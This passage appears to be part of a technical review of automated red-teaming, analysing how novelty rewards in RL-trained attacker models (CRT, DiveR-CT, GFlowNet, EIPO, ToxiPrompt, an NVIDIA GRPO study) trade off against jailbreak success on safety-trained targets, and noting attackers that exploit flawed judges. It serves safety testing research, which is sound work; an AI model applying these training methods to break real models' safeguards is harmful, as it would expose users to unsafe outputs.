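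The prompts PPO + Novelty wrote during training were no better. Lee and colleagues wanted to collect the high-reward prompts from training and train a new attacker on them, as they do in their own method. GFlowNet training produced 9,021 such prompts, while PPO + Novelty produced none. In their method, a prompt enters the collection only if a judge scores it above 0.7 and its log-probability under the reference model is above −100. The second test removes very unnatural text. For a prompt of 20 tokens (words or parts of words), it requires an average probability of about 0.7% per token. If they applied the same tests to PPO + Novelty, a few successes in garbled language could have gone uncounted.

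The diversity score of 0.85 is also less informative than a similar score from Hong and colleagues would be, because Lee and colleagues measure diversity over all prompts, including failed ones. On Llama-2-7b-chat, the score therefore covers only failed prompts. Lee and colleagues note that an attacker writing at random would have the highest diversity.

Of the remaining targets, PPO + Novelty found prompts that worked against GPT-2 and Dolly, but they were less diverse than those from GFlowNet + MLE. Against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it struck what Lee and colleagues call a moderate balance, though it still fell well short of GFlowNet + MLE. PPO + Novelty therefore produced too little variety against the weak targets, while its prompts for two of the three safety-trained targets were varied but ineffective. The reward formula predicts roughly this pattern if the weight was the same for every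 target.

### Whether there was any reward to find

The obvious alternative explanation for the 0.00% is that the attacker never saw a successful attack, so it could not learn to produce one. Lee and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their own method. Plain GFlowNet training did well against GPT-2 and Dolly but much worse against the safety-trained targets. Novelty dominance cannot explain this decline, because plain GFlowNet training uses no novelty reward. They suggest that the reward became sparse, meaning that too few prompts drew a harmful response for the attacker to learn from.

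Sparse reward cannot be the whole explanation for PPO + Novelty's results, because REINFORCE found a working attack on both Gemma and Llama-2-7b-chat, though each time it wrote that single prompt over and over. REINFORCE and PPO + Novelty started from the same fine-tuned GPT-2 and used the same judge, so REINFORCE's success shows that an attacker of this size could find a working attack.

The starting attacker's prompts succeeded against Llama-2-7b-chat 0.17% of the time. At that rate, about one in five batches of 128 prompts, the batch size Lee and colleagues use for GFlowNet training, would contain a success. An attacker that learned nothing in training would still succeed 0.17% of the time, but the trained PPO + Novelty attacker never succeeded.

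The starting rate on Gemma is uncertain because the main table gives 3.94% and the appendix gives 14.99% for the same experiment. Another table, which covers versions of Gemma after further safety training, has a row that repeats the original model's results for several attackers. The starting rate in that row appears to be 0.39%, in a column that seems to have been swapped with the one next to it. Even at 0.39%, an unchanged attacker would succeed about 20 times in the 5,120 prompts used to calculate the Gemma average. PPO + Novelty's training therefore seems to have removed successes that the attacker already had.

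Sparse reward alone should not cause a drop like this. If the success term gave no signal and nothing else pushed the attacker, it would stay roughly where it started. Something in the reward moved it away from prompts that sometimes worked, and the novelty rewards are the obvious candidate. The starting attacker had learned from a limited collection of harmful requests, so its successful prompts may have resembled one another. If so, a novelty reward would favor writing about something else.

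There is weaker evidence for the other half of the diagnosis, that novelty rose during training. Lee and colleagues describe the starting attacker's prompts as diverse but ineffective, so much of the 0.85 diversity may have been present before training. They do not report how diversity and success changed during the PPO + Novelty run.

*DiveR-CT* gives another reason to doubt that starting with few successes is enough to cause failure. Its untrained attacker succeeded only 0.1% of the time against GPT2-alpaca, below the 0.17% on Llama-2-7b-chat, yet it reports that CRT reached a success rate of 86.8% on GPT2-alpaca. The two cases differ in their judges as well as their targets, and the outcome may depend on how quickly the reward grows after the attacker's first success. The attacker gets a useful signal before it succeeds if the judge's scores rise gradually as attacks improve, but not if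 almost every failure scores near zero.

The decline of plain GFlowNet isn't clear evidence for sparsity either. Its reward multiplies the judge's score by a measure of how natural the prompt is, and each factor has its own setting. Lee and colleagues warn that with the wrong setting, the attacker would concentrate on natural prompts and stop writing harmful ones. GFlowNet may therefore have declined because of a milder form of the same problem, with naturalness rather than novelty outweighing the judge's score.

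Sparse reward and novelty dominance can both contribute, because when attacks rarely succeed against a target, novelty dominates at a lower weight. Reducing the novelty weight should bring back some success if novelty is dominating, but it will not help if the attacker cannot find a working attack. Lee and colleagues do not report a run of PPO + Novelty with a lower weight.

### How the judge affects the result

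Lee and colleagues also trained against Gemma and Llama-2-7b-chat with the hate-speech classifier instead of Llama-Guard. The classifier was easy to fool and gave high scores to prompts that the target had refused. They report that PPO + Novelty and REINFORCE exploited this weakness on both targets.

These false successes are useless to a tester, but they help explain the 0.00%. They show that the PPO + Novelty code was not simply broken, since the attacker could learn from the success term on the same two targets when success was easier to obtain. With Llama-Guard as the judge, the reward was much rarer, and the attacker stopped finding it. The attacker learns only from the judge's score, so how robust a target appears depends on the judge as well as the target.

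The choice of judge may also explain why CRT's results on Llama-2-7b-chat vary between studies. Hong and colleagues counted 196 successes using a toxicity classifier that takes only the response as input, while Lee and colleagues counted none using Llama-Guard. The two studies also used different starting attackers and possibly different weights, so the judge is only one possible explanation.

### A control with the same algorithm

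PPO + Novelty differs from REINFORCE in its two novelty rewards, its entropy bonus and its training algorithm, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the novelty rewards. PPO limits how far one batch can move the attacker, so a rare success may have less effect than it would under REINFORCE. The entropy bonus could also have lowered success if its weight was high, since success dropped considerably when Hong and colleagues set it to 1.0. The missing experiment is a run of PPO against Gemma with the novelty weights at zero and everything else unchanged.

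*DiveR-CT* trains both a success-only attacker and CRT with PPO, starting from the same instruction-tuned GPT-2 and using the same judge, with three seeds for each. Against GPT2-alpaca, CRT at its default weights succeeded 86.8% of the time, compared with 88.5% for the success-only attacker. CRT's successful attacks were much more diverse, with an average embedding distance between them of 0.36, compared with 0.03 for the success-only attacker.

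The experiment then changed the target to Llama-2-7b-chat or Llama-3-8B-Instruct while keeping CRT's weights the same. Training used 384,000 prompts instead of 512,000. CRT's success rate fell sharply on both targets, and *DiveR-CT* describes CRT as sacrificing success to maintain diversity.

The success-only attacker apparently held up much better. *DiveR-CT*'s own method trains the attacker to reach a required average score from the judge, which was set to 0.6 in this experiment to match the success-only attacker's success rate. On GPT2-alpaca, required scores of 0.5 and 0.7 had produced success rates of 48.5% and 68.6%, respectively. If the same relation held on the harder targets, the success-only attacker succeeded roughly 60% of the time.

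Both attackers in this comparison used PPO, so the choice of algorithm can't explain the difference in attack success. Besides the novelty rewards, the attackers differed in two ways. One is the entropy bonus, but *DiveR-CT* lists a weight of only 0.001 for it, a tenth of the weight that Hong and colleagues used. The other is a penalty for gibberish, which appears in the formula for CRT but not in the one for the success-only attacker. This penalty seems unlikely to have lowered CRT's attack success so much, since Hong and colleagues found that all their attackers easily learned to avoid it. The novelty rewards, each with a weight of 1.0, are by far the most likely cause.

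The outcome was also less extreme than PPO + Novelty's. CRT lost only part of its success, as the judge still counted some of its prompts as successes against both targets. Novelty made up a larger share of the reward than it had on GPT2-alpaca. Part of the loss could also reflect a slow start, because *DiveR-CT*, like Hong and colleagues, counts prompts from the whole of training.

A more serious problem is that the judge counted harmless replies as successes. In the examples *DiveR-CT* prints for the success-only attacker, both targets politely decline to answer, and the judge scores the refusals as toxic. CRT's examples include silly remarks about animals that drew cheerful replies and toxicity scores close to 100%. The success-only attacker may have found a mistake in the judge and repeated it, so the 60% is not a reliable measure of how often it broke the targets.

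This objection does not undermine the comparison as a test of the reward formula, because an attacker receives the same reward for a false alarm as for a real success. The success-only attacker kept earning that reward, while the attacker with added novelty rewards earned much less of it. But the comparison cannot show that CRT missed real attacks that the success-only attacker would have found.

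### Who tuned the weights

Both studies in which novelty rewards did badly proposed a replacement for CRT. Researchers usually know their own method better than a rival's and have more reason to tune it, so the details of the set-up matter.

Lee and colleagues give few such details for PPO + Novelty. Their implementation appendix lists the batch size, learning rate and reward settings for GFlowNet, but not the novelty or entropy weights for PPO + Novelty, and it does not mention tuning them. They also do not make clear how many times they trained the attacker. They report the Gemma figures as averages over five runs, but these may be five samples of 1,024 prompts from one trained attacker, in which case the 0.00% comes from a single training run.

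Too little training time is a less likely explanation. On Llama-2-7b-chat, PPO + Novelty trained for four days and seven hours, while GFlowNet trained for under two days. Some of PPO + Novelty's time must have gone into comparing new prompts with old ones, so the two methods may differ less in number of prompts than in hours.

*DiveR-CT* reports its settings more openly. It kept CRT at Hong and colleagues' default weights on the two harder targets, but adjusted its own method's required score to match the success-only attacker. That adjustment was legitimate because it was meant to compare diversity at similar success rates. But nobody had tuned CRT's weights for these targets, although Hong and colleagues had warned that tuning might be necessary.

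The two studies are therefore good evidence that CRT's default weights do not transfer from weak targets to robust ones, but weaker evidence about what a well-tuned novelty reward could achieve. PPO + Novelty's moderate result on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct suggests that safety training does not always cause novelty rewards to favour harmless variety over successful attacks.

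## Experiments that change the weight of the diversity term

Comparing whole methods does not show which of their differences lowered attack success. A better test changes only the weight of the diversity term and keeps the attacker, target, judge, algorithm and training length the same. If success then falls, either the new weight caused it or the runs differed by chance, which a researcher can check by repeating them with other random seeds. Testing several weights also helps show whether success declines steadily or drops sharply at some point.

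### Lowering the weight of success in CRT

*DiveR-CT* reports CRT runs against GPT2-alpaca with the success term weighted at 1.0 (the default), 0.4 and 0.3, while both novelty rewards stayed at 1.0. Only the ratio between weights affects which prompt gets a higher reward, so cutting the success weight to 0.4 amounts to multiplying the novelty weights by 2.5.

| Success weight | Novelty weight relative to success | Attack success rate | Wording diversity (1 − SelfBLEU) | Mean embedding distance |
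|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 |
| 0.4 | 2.5 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 |

Each row averages three runs, and both diversity columns cover only successful attacks. The standard errors of the success rates are between 1 and 6 percentage points, much smaller than the drops from row to row. So on this target, giving novelty more weight lowered attack success.

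The novelty rewards remain the most likely cause, although a lower success weight also strengthens every other term. The KL penalty and the entropy bonus stay tiny even after a threefold increase, and the gibberish penalty is as unlikely a cause here as it was on the harder targets.

Success was still 44% at the lowest weight, so none of these runs reached novelty dominance. GPT2-alpaca is also an easy target. A sweep on Llama-2-7b-chat or Llama-3-8B-Instruct would have been more useful, because CRT's success had dropped sharply on those models at the default weights. If raising the success weight above 1.0 had restored it, that would have confirmed that novelty caused the drop, but *DiveR-CT* reports CRT on those targets only at the default.

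### What the lost success bought

The success-only attacker on the same target is roughly equivalent to a run with a novelty weight of zero. Compared with that attacker, CRT's default weights raised the mean embedding distance from 0.03 to 0.36 and lowered success by less than two percentage points, which is within the error. Raising the relative novelty weight further, from 1.0 to 3.3, lowered success by another 42 points and didn't increase the distance.

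Wording became more varied as success fell by those 42 points, but nearly all of the gain came from the first cut to the success weight. Cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.4 raised wording diversity by 0.232 and lowered success by 17.6 points. Cutting it again to 0.3 raised diversity by 0.027, about the size of the error, and lowered success by another 24.8 points. The share of three-word sequences that were distinct similarly rose from 44% to 67% with the first cut, then to 68% with the second.

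The Vendi score, which estimates how many effectively different items a sample contains, gave a different result from the other measures. A thousand prompts in 80 tight clusters would score about 80. The scores here are divided by sample size. The score calculated from wording rose mainly in the second step, from 0.559 to 0.767, but the standard errors are 0.149 and 0.113, so the rise could be chance. The score calculated from embeddings was 0.076, 0.084 and 0.083, or about 80 effectively different attacks per thousand at every weight.

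This is a bad trade for a tester who wants coverage. Each run produced 512,000 prompts, so successes fell from about 444,000 to 227,000, and those that remained didn't cover a wider range of meanings. The new wording wasn't more realistic either. *DiveR-CT* compares the attacks with a public dataset of harmful requests, and the overlap in two-word sequences fell from 0.019 at the default weight to 0.011 at the lowest, although the error on the first figure is large.

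Another run suggests that the problem is partly how CRT measures novelty. With the success weight at 0.4, *DiveR-CT* replaced each prompt's average similarity to the whole history with its average similarity to the 16 nearest earlier prompts.

| CRT version | Attack success rate | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.363 | 0.084 |
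| Whole history, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.355 | 0.083 |
| 16 nearest prompts, success weight 0.4 | 48.1% | 0.387 | 0.102 |

The first and third rows differ only in the novelty measure. The nearest-neighbour version's success was 21 points lower, but it increased variety in meaning somewhat, which lowering the success weight had not done.

A likely reason for the drop is that the nearest-neighbour reward varies more from prompt to prompt. Suppose a repeated attack has an average similarity of 0.3 to the whole history and a prompt on a new subject has 0.2. Switching to the new subject earns an extra 0.1. Against only the 16 nearest prompts, the repeated attack might have a similarity of 0.95 and the new subject 0.5, so the same switch earns 0.45. Novelty then has several times as much influence, although the nominal weight is 1.0 in both cases. A designer who changes the novelty measure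 therefore has to retune the weight, even for the same target.

### How steep the decline was

In the simplest version of the reward formula, where each option has a fixed novelty, the attacker should switch from nearly all attacks to nearly all harmless prompts at some weight. The CRT runs did not show this switch. The three runs had a mean attack success rate of 44.4% with a standard error of 5.5 points, so each must have ended between roughly 33% and 56%. They therefore could not have been a mixture of runs that kept their success and runs that lost all of it.

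The version in which repeated prompts lose novelty fits better. In that version, the best share of attacks was p/(2λ), capped at 1, and adding a success weight w makes it wp/(2λ). As w decreases, success should therefore stay at its ceiling at first and then fall in proportion to w. A proportional fall from 69.2% would give 51.9% at a weight of 0.3. The measured 44.4% is a little lower, but the difference is within the uncertainty. However, three weights are too few to establish the shape of a curve, and the sweep included no weights below 0.3.

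*DiveR-CT* also chose the weights 0.4 and 0.3 because they gave roughly the success rates needed for comparison with its own method. Choosing weights this way favours middling success rates, so the decline may be steeper around these weights than the table suggests. It still isn't a true jump, because then no weight would have given a middling success rate.

The success rates are also averages over all of training. An attacker that succeeded 80% of the time in the first half and 9% in the second would average about 44%. So although success declined gradually from one weight to the next, it may have dropped suddenly within a run.

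### Adding a diversity reward to GRPO

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a 2026 paper from NVIDIA, tests a diversity reward with newer models. Its attacker, Qwen3-8B, wrote five attacks for each training input, and GRPO compared them with one another. Each input named a harmful goal, a specific example of it and a way to disguise the request. A language model acted as judge, using yes-or-no questions written for that goal. The researchers trained the attacker with and without the diversity reward in two configurations.

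| | Configuration A | Configuration B |
|---|---|---|
| Target and judge | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12b-it |
| Training | 1 pass through the data | 3 passes |
| Success on goals seen in training | Slightly lower with the diversity reward | Extremely low with the diversity reward |
| Success on new goals | Higher with the diversity reward | Not reported for the collapsed run |
| Diversity of successful attacks | Higher with the diversity reward | Not reported for the collapsed run |

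Configuration B was the best one without the diversity reward, and its attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the goals seen in training, but training collapsed when the researchers added the reward. They could not explain why and suggest that further tuning might fix it. They weighted the success and diversity rewards equally and lacked the computing power to try other weights. Every result comes from a single run.

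Within each configuration, the stated difference between runs is whether they include the diversity reward, a comparison that was missing for PPO + Novelty. A fall from 85% to almost nothing is hard to attribute to ordinary variation between runs, although reinforcement learning sometimes collapses by chance. The researchers say that adding the reward made learning less stable and that some runs collapsed. This is moderately good evidence that a diversity reward can make an attacker fail when it would otherwise have done well.

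Comparing the two configurations gives much weaker evidence about when collapse happens, because they differ in target, judge and length of training. Configuration A stopped after about 280 updates, while B was set to run for about 850. A might also have collapsed with more training, or Gemma may have made successes rarer at a critical moment.

It is also unclear whether the collapse was novelty dominance, because the researchers report only success rates for the failed run, not whether novelty rose. Their diversity reward differs from CRT's. Before training, they had the untrained Qwen3-8B write a set of reference attacks, and an attack earned a higher reward when its average similarity to that set was lower. The set never changed, so an attacker could keep earning the full reward by repeating one odd prompt that resembled none of the references. The collapsed attacker may have written varied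 prompts that failed, or it may have repeated one useless prompt.

The gains in configuration A also call for some caution, because the researchers measured diversity with the same embedding model that supplied the diversity reward. The attacker was therefore evaluated on a measure it had trained on. When the researchers read the attacks, they could not identify any additional features in the ones from the run with the reward. There was also little lost diversity to restore, since the best attackers trained without the reward were only slightly less diverse than the untrained model. The inputs, with up to 100 examples and 20 disguises for each goal, already supplied much of the variety.

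The higher success on new goals is harder to dismiss, since the reward did not measure it directly. The researchers scored those goals with programmatic checks from garak, an open-source tool for finding vulnerabilities in language models. These checks can miss harmful answers and flag harmless ones, but the attacker could not learn to exploit those errors because the training reward did not use the checks.

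### A discrepancy in the reward scale

The paper gives two values for the reward for a successful attack in its best configuration. The main text and the appendix on training length give 1.0, while the appendix on the diversity reward gives 0.2 for what it describes as the same configuration. All three give 0 for a failed attack and −0.2 for badly formatted output.

Without a diversity reward, the size of the success reward would hardly matter. In a group of well-formatted attacks, some of which succeed, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are the same whether a success earns 1.0 or 0.2. The size matters much more when a diversity reward is added at full weight. Suppose the diversity reward subtracts a prompt's average similarity to the reference set, which is 0.6 for an attack that always works and 0.3 for a harmless prompt. The harmless prompt gets −0.3. The attack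 gets 0.4 if success earns 1.0, but −0.4 if success earns 0.2, which is less than the harmless prompt gets.

With the smaller reward, "equally weighted" would mean that diversity could outweigh a perfect attack, which would make the collapse much easier to explain. But the appendix also gives 0.2 for configuration A, which did not collapse, so the scale cannot be the whole explanation. The 0.2 may be a misprint, or the diversity experiments may have used a different scale from the main ones. The paper does not make clear which is right. If only the runs with the diversity reward used 0.2, the comparison in configuration B changed the reward scale as well as adding the diversity reward.

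### Changing the temperature of the reward

An attacker can swing between success and variety even without a novelty reward. Lee and colleagues showed this by varying the temperature, a single setting in the reward of their GFlowNet attacker, which writes prompts in proportion to their reward. With the temperature written as T, to keep it apart from the KL weight β, the reward is

$$R(x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log s(x,y)\right]\right)\cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)^{1/\gamma}$$

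where s is the judge's score for the target's response y to the prompt x. The second factor measures how natural the prompt is, and its own setting, γ, was 1 by default. A lower temperature makes differences in the judge's score count for more.

Suppose two equally natural attacks score 0.9 and 0.8. At T = 1, the attacker should write the better one 1.1 times as often as the other. At T = 0.1, the ratio is about 3, and at T = 0.01 it is about 130,000, so the attacker almost never writes the second attack even though it works nearly as well. But at T = 1, the attacker should write the better attack only 90 times as often as a harmless prompt that scores 0.01. Harmless prompts outnumber working attacks by far more than that, so most of what the attacker writes will fail.

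The sweep covered temperatures from 0.01 to 0.1 in steps of 0.01, plus 1.0. Plain GFlowNet training either reached a high success rate but lost much of its diversity, or stayed diverse but succeeded far less often. GFlowNet + MLE was much less sensitive to the temperature.

Their examples help explain why the right temperature is hard to find. Two of the attacks they list have nearly the same success factor, but the log-probability under the reference model is about −26 for a short, general one and −83 for a longer, more specific one. The long attack can be compared with an invented harmless prompt that is as natural as the short attack and has a judge score of 0.01. At T = 0.07, the attacker should write the long attack about 5,000 times as often as the harmless prompt. At T = 0.09, it should write the harmless prompt about 400 times as often as the long attack. Two steps of the sweep reverse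 the preference because the temperature divides a logarithm inside an exponential.

This sweep supports a causal claim because only the temperature changed. But raising the temperature flattens the differences between good and bad attacks and gives naturalness more influence relative to the judge's score, so it is not the same as raising a novelty weight. The change in results shows that a success term that is too weak can produce varied but unsuccessful attacks, whatever the rest of the reward favours.

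### Gradual decline or sudden collapse

The CRT sweep is the best causal evidence that novelty lowers success, because it covers three weights with three runs at each. Success declined gradually as the weight increased, at least when averaged over training. The NVIDIA experiment has the only result close to total failure, but it used the diversity reward either at full weight or not at all, so it cannot show whether success would have declined gradually at the weights in between.

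Attack success may collapse more suddenly with GRPO than with the PPO training used in the CRT sweep. When every attack in a group fails, GRPO cancels the novelty weight and rewards the most novel failure at full strength. The untrained attacker in the NVIDIA experiment succeeded about a third of the time on the goals seen in training. If attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, about 13% of its groups of five would contain no success, and 59% would if the success rate fell to 10%. As the success rate falls, novelty therefore determines the rewards in more groups, which can lower the success rate further.

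Such a spiral would fit the collapse in configuration B. It would also fit the attacker's survival in A, if success there never fell far enough to start one. But the researchers do not report how many groups failed completely or how success changed from one update to the next. Testing this explanation would require several runs at each of several diversity weights, including zero, against the same robust target. If a spiral is responsible, the share of groups that fail completely should rise before the collapse, and removing the division by the standard deviation should prevent the spiral.

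## Trials of constraints, priorities and conditional rewards

A novelty weight that suits one target can fail on another, and finding a good one takes many training runs. Several methods avoid this search by changing how they combine the rewards for attack success and novelty. Some adjust the balance automatically during training, and others reward novelty only when the attack works.

### Setting a required level of success

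*DiveR-CT* turns success into a requirement and leaves novelty as the quantity to maximise. The designer picks a threshold d for the judge's average score, and training looks for the attacker that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[N(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[R(y)] \ge d$$

Here N(x) combines the two novelty rewards with the small KL penalty and entropy bonus. A second requirement of the same form limits gibberish. The reasoning is that a response scored 0.96 is hardly more useful to a tester than one scored 0.83, especially when the judge is imperfect. Optimizing the attacker to raise an already high score reduces variety for little benefit.

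Reinforcement learning needs a single number to maximise, so *DiveR-CT* multiplies the success term by a weight λₛ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, and adjusts it after each batch. Leaving out a small momentum term, the rule is

$$\lambda_s \leftarrow \lambda_s\, e^{\,0.2\,\lambda_s\,(d-\bar{R})}$$

where R̄ is the judge's average score in the batch. The multiplier starts at 1, and the settings cap it at 10.

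Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the attacker's average score stays at 0.3. The first update raises the multiplier only to 1.08, but the rise accelerates because the multiplier also appears in the exponent. It reaches about 4.0 after ten updates and hits the cap on the thirteenth. If the average score then climbs to 0.8, the multiplier falls to 8.2, then 7.0, and more slowly after that. It takes more than 40 updates to return to 1.

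The novelty weights stay at 1.0 throughout, so a multiplier of 10 is equivalent to cutting them to 0.1. This happens early in training, when it is most useful because even a small novelty weight can outweigh success. In the run that *DiveR-CT* plots, the multiplier jumped to its cap at the start and stayed above the chart's range for roughly the first 200 steps.

After that, the multiplier and the average score rose and fell in waves, with the multiplier lagging slightly. *DiveR-CT* argues that these waves help because the aim is to produce prompts rather than an attacker. While the requirement is unmet, the attacker can move away from its old attacks, and when it returns to successful ones, the novelty rewards steer it towards new subjects. Engineers usually dislike such waves because a system that must be safe should meet its requirement all the time.

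### Diversity at matched success rates

*DiveR-CT* compares its method with CRT in attacks on GPT2-alpaca, with three runs per setting. CRT's success weights of 0.4 and 0.3 come from the weight sweep and were chosen to give similar success rates.

| Method | Attack success rate | Wording diversity (1 − SelfBLEU) | Mean embedding distance | Vendi score from embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DiveR-CT*, threshold 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.746 | 0.378 | 0.110 |
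| CRT, success weight 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.570 | 0.360 | 0.076 |
| *DiveR-CT*, threshold 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.834 | 0.391 | 0.123 |
| CRT, success weight 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.802 | 0.363 | 0.084 |
| *DiveR-CT*, threshold 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.843 | 0.402 | 0.128 |
| CRT, success weight 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.829 | 0.355 | 0.083 |

The constrained attacker is ahead in every comparison here, but the differences in mean embedding distance and the two smaller differences in wording are within the error. The clearest gain is in the Vendi score, which corresponds to about 110 to 128 effectively different attacks per thousand, against 76 to 84 for CRT. On two measures in the appendix, CRT is slightly ahead at the middle success level. For example, 67.3% of its three-word sequences were distinct, compared with 64.8% for the constrained attacker.

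The success rates are close to the thresholds, so the attacker must have met the requirement with most scores near either 0 or 1. A prompt counts as a success if the judge scores the response above 0.5. If every prompt had scored about 0.7, the success rate at the 0.7 threshold would have been near 100%, but it was 68.6%. If scores averaged 0.7 over training and the failures averaged 0.1, the successes averaged about 0.97.

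So the attacker mostly mixed strong attacks with failures, and at the 0.5 threshold about half of its prompts failed. The argument about 0.96 and 0.83 would suggest that it would instead collect many slightly milder attacks. The requirement allows this mixing because it applies to the batch average. An attacker can satisfy it by repeating one reliable attack half the time and writing harmless prompts the other half. The diversity figures cover only successful attacks, so the failures did not inflate them, but the tester still has to run the failed prompts.

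### Which change produced the gain

The method changes CRT in two main ways, and *DiveR-CT* also tests them separately. The second change is the nearest-neighbour embedding reward. Suppose a new prompt has an average similarity of 0.4 to its 16 nearest earlier prompts, so its novelty is 0.6. Once the history includes eight near-copies of that prompt, they make up half of its nearest neighbours, and the novelty of another copy falls to 0.3. After 16 near-copies it is close to zero, however many prompts the history contains.

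When the threshold stayed at 0.7 but novelty was again measured against the whole history, the constrained attacker had a success rate of 69.2%, the same as CRT with a success weight of 0.4. Both attackers used the same type of novelty reward, but the constrained one had a Vendi score of 0.117, compared with 0.084 for CRT. Using the 16 nearest neighbours instead raised the constrained attacker's score only to 0.123, a difference within the error. At the lower success level, CRT with the nearest-neighbour reward scored 0.102 and the full method scored 0.128. Both changes seem to help, and the constraint contributes at least as much as the new measure of novelty.

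The constraint probably increases variety because the success weight changes during training, either in the early push towards success or in the later waves. If the multiplier settled at a single value, the attacker would be maximising the same kind of weighted sum as a CRT attacker with that success weight. The gibberish requirement contributes little to the gain, since turning it back into an ordinary reward lowered the Vendi score only to 0.120. The full method also estimates the success and novelty rewards separately during training, which may contribute, but no run isolates that effect.

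*DiveR-CT* presents its results as evidence that earlier methods put too much weight on success, the opposite of novelty dominance. It argues that maximising the judge's score confines the attacker to a small region and encourages it to exploit the judge's mistakes. This explanation fits GPT2-alpaca, where CRT had more success than it needed, but not the Llama targets, where CRT lost much of its success at the same weights. The CRT sweep showed that even on GPT2-alpaca the weight was only part of the problem.

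Against both Llama targets, the constrained attacker succeeded more often than CRT and its successful attacks were more diverse. But many of those successes, like many of CRT's, may be harmless joking replies that the judge scored as toxic.

A constraint also needs a threshold that the attacker can reach. If the target is too robust, the multiplier rises to its cap and stays there. At the cap, a single novelty reward has a relative weight of 0.1. With the novelty values from the earlier worked example, varied harmless prompts still earn more than a repeated attack that succeeds less than 8% of the time. A higher cap would help against such a target, but if no attack succeeds, the success term provides no useful signal at any multiplier.

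### Putting the task reward first

The designer of a constraint has to guess what level of success is reachable. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) instead estimate that level during training, using a method called extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimisation (EIPO). EIPO is the fix that Hong and colleagues suggest for CRT, and Zhang-Wei Hong is an author of both papers. The method comes from research on video games, where the task reward is the game score and the novelty bonus rewards the player for reaching unfamiliar situations.

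Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a player at the junction of two corridors. One contains the task reward, and the other contains nothing but unfamiliar ground. At the start, everything is unfamiliar, so a player that maximises the sum may go down the empty corridor. They therefore require the player trained on both rewards to earn as much task reward as the best player trained on the task alone:

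$$J_{\text{task}}(\pi_{\text{mixed}}) = \max_{\pi} J_{\text{task}}(\pi)$$

where J is the expected total reward. Novelty can then decide only between players that are equally good at the task.

The right-hand side is unknown, so EIPO trains a second player on the task reward alone and uses that player's return as an estimate. The mixed player maximises (1 + α) times the task reward plus the novelty bonus. α rises in proportion to the gap when the mixed player earns less task reward than the task-only player, and falls when it earns more, but never below zero.

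Suppose the success-only attacker succeeds 60% of the time and the mixed attacker 20%. The 40-point gap raises α, so success counts for more. If the mixed attacker later reaches 70%, α falls and novelty regains influence. If neither attacker has ever succeeded, there is no gap, and the novelty bonus can drive the search. Once the mixed attacker finds a working attack, the success-only attacker can learn from it too, because EIPO uses each attacker's attempts to train both. This automatically raises the success rate that the mixed attacker must match.

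Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games against a method that used the same novelty weight in every game. A player with a novelty bonus did far better than one without it in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where points are rare, but worse in *James Bond*. EIPO matched the better player in both games, and Chen and colleagues report consistent gains across all 61. This is good evidence that setting the novelty weight automatically can remove the need to tune it for each task.

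Red-teaming differs from these games in two ways that matter for EIPO. EIPO alternates between two policies and reuses data from one to train the other, assuming that they behave similarly. If one attacker collapses to repeating a single prompt that the other, more varied attacker rarely writes, the data from one may be of little use to the other. The novelty bonus is also less likely to fade in red-teaming than in a game.

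EIPO's requirement is also strict for a tester who wants coverage. If one attack always works and 20 different attacks each work 80% of the time, the requirement favours the single attack, because the others succeed 20 percentage points less often. *DiveR-CT* with a threshold of 0.8 would allow all 20. EIPO is well designed to stop novelty from dominating, but it could produce something closer to mode collapse than the tester wants.

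### Novelty first, success second

*ToxiPrompt* (Lee and Lee, 2026) reverses this order. Its first stage trains an attacker, a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for novelty in wording and meaning, with no success term. A second model then paraphrases the most novel prompts. The second stage continues training the same attacker and adds a success term based on the highest toxicity score among several of the target's responses. This term has a weight of 6.0, and novelty has a weight of 0.25.

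After the first stage, the attacker may seldom succeed, so the second stage has to reward progress before an attack fully works. Lee and Lee pass the toxicity score through an S-shaped function whose midpoint rises from 0.22 to 0.45 during training. At the start, raising a failed prompt's score from 0.02 to 0.10 adds about 0.65 to the reward, more than the 0.25 that novelty can add. By the end, the same increase adds only about 0.05, so novelty matters more among prompts that still fail.

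The small novelty weight offers less protection than it seems to, because Lee and Lee divide each reward by the batch average. If every prompt in a late batch scores 0.02 for toxicity, the success term contributes about 0.03 to each reward and novelty contributes up to 0.25. Dividing by the average turns small differences in novelty into large differences in reward, much as GRPO does when every attempt in a group fails.

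Lee and Lee choose a version of the attacker by the harmonic mean of its diversity D and toxicity T, 2DT/(D + T). An attacker with a diversity of 1.0 and a toxicity of 0.01 has an ordinary average of 0.505 but a harmonic mean of 0.02, so this measure rules out an attacker with plenty of variety and no success. However, it does not require the same prompts to be both diverse and toxic, because they average each quantity over the whole set before combining the two.

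Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was also the main target. Against it, the method scored 0.651 for toxicity and only 0.030 for SelfBLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. CRT scored 0.158 for toxicity and 0.466 for SelfBLEU, making it the least successful and most repetitive of the five methods. Novelty dominance would at least have produced varied prompts, so it doesn't explain CRT's result. A poor fit between CRT and this set-up is more likely.

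The examples raise a more serious doubt about the method's scores. The five highest-scoring prompts contain long strings of obscene words from several languages, and most of the target's replies are incoherent. Such strings share few word sequences, which keeps SelfBLEU low, and replies that repeat the obscenities get high toxicity scores. Three people rated 20 responses from each method for harmfulness, and this method averaged 0.850 against 0.517 for the next best. But Lee and Lee drew those responses from each method's 30 most harmful, so the ratings reflect its best results, not its typical ones. The benefit of starting with novelty is also unclear, because none of their five ablation runs removes only the novelty training from the first stage.

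### Multiplying novelty by success

All of these methods add the rewards at some point, so a prompt can earn a novelty reward even if the attack fails. A designer can prevent this by multiplying the rewards instead. The following example compares the two rules, with a novelty weight of 1 in the sum.

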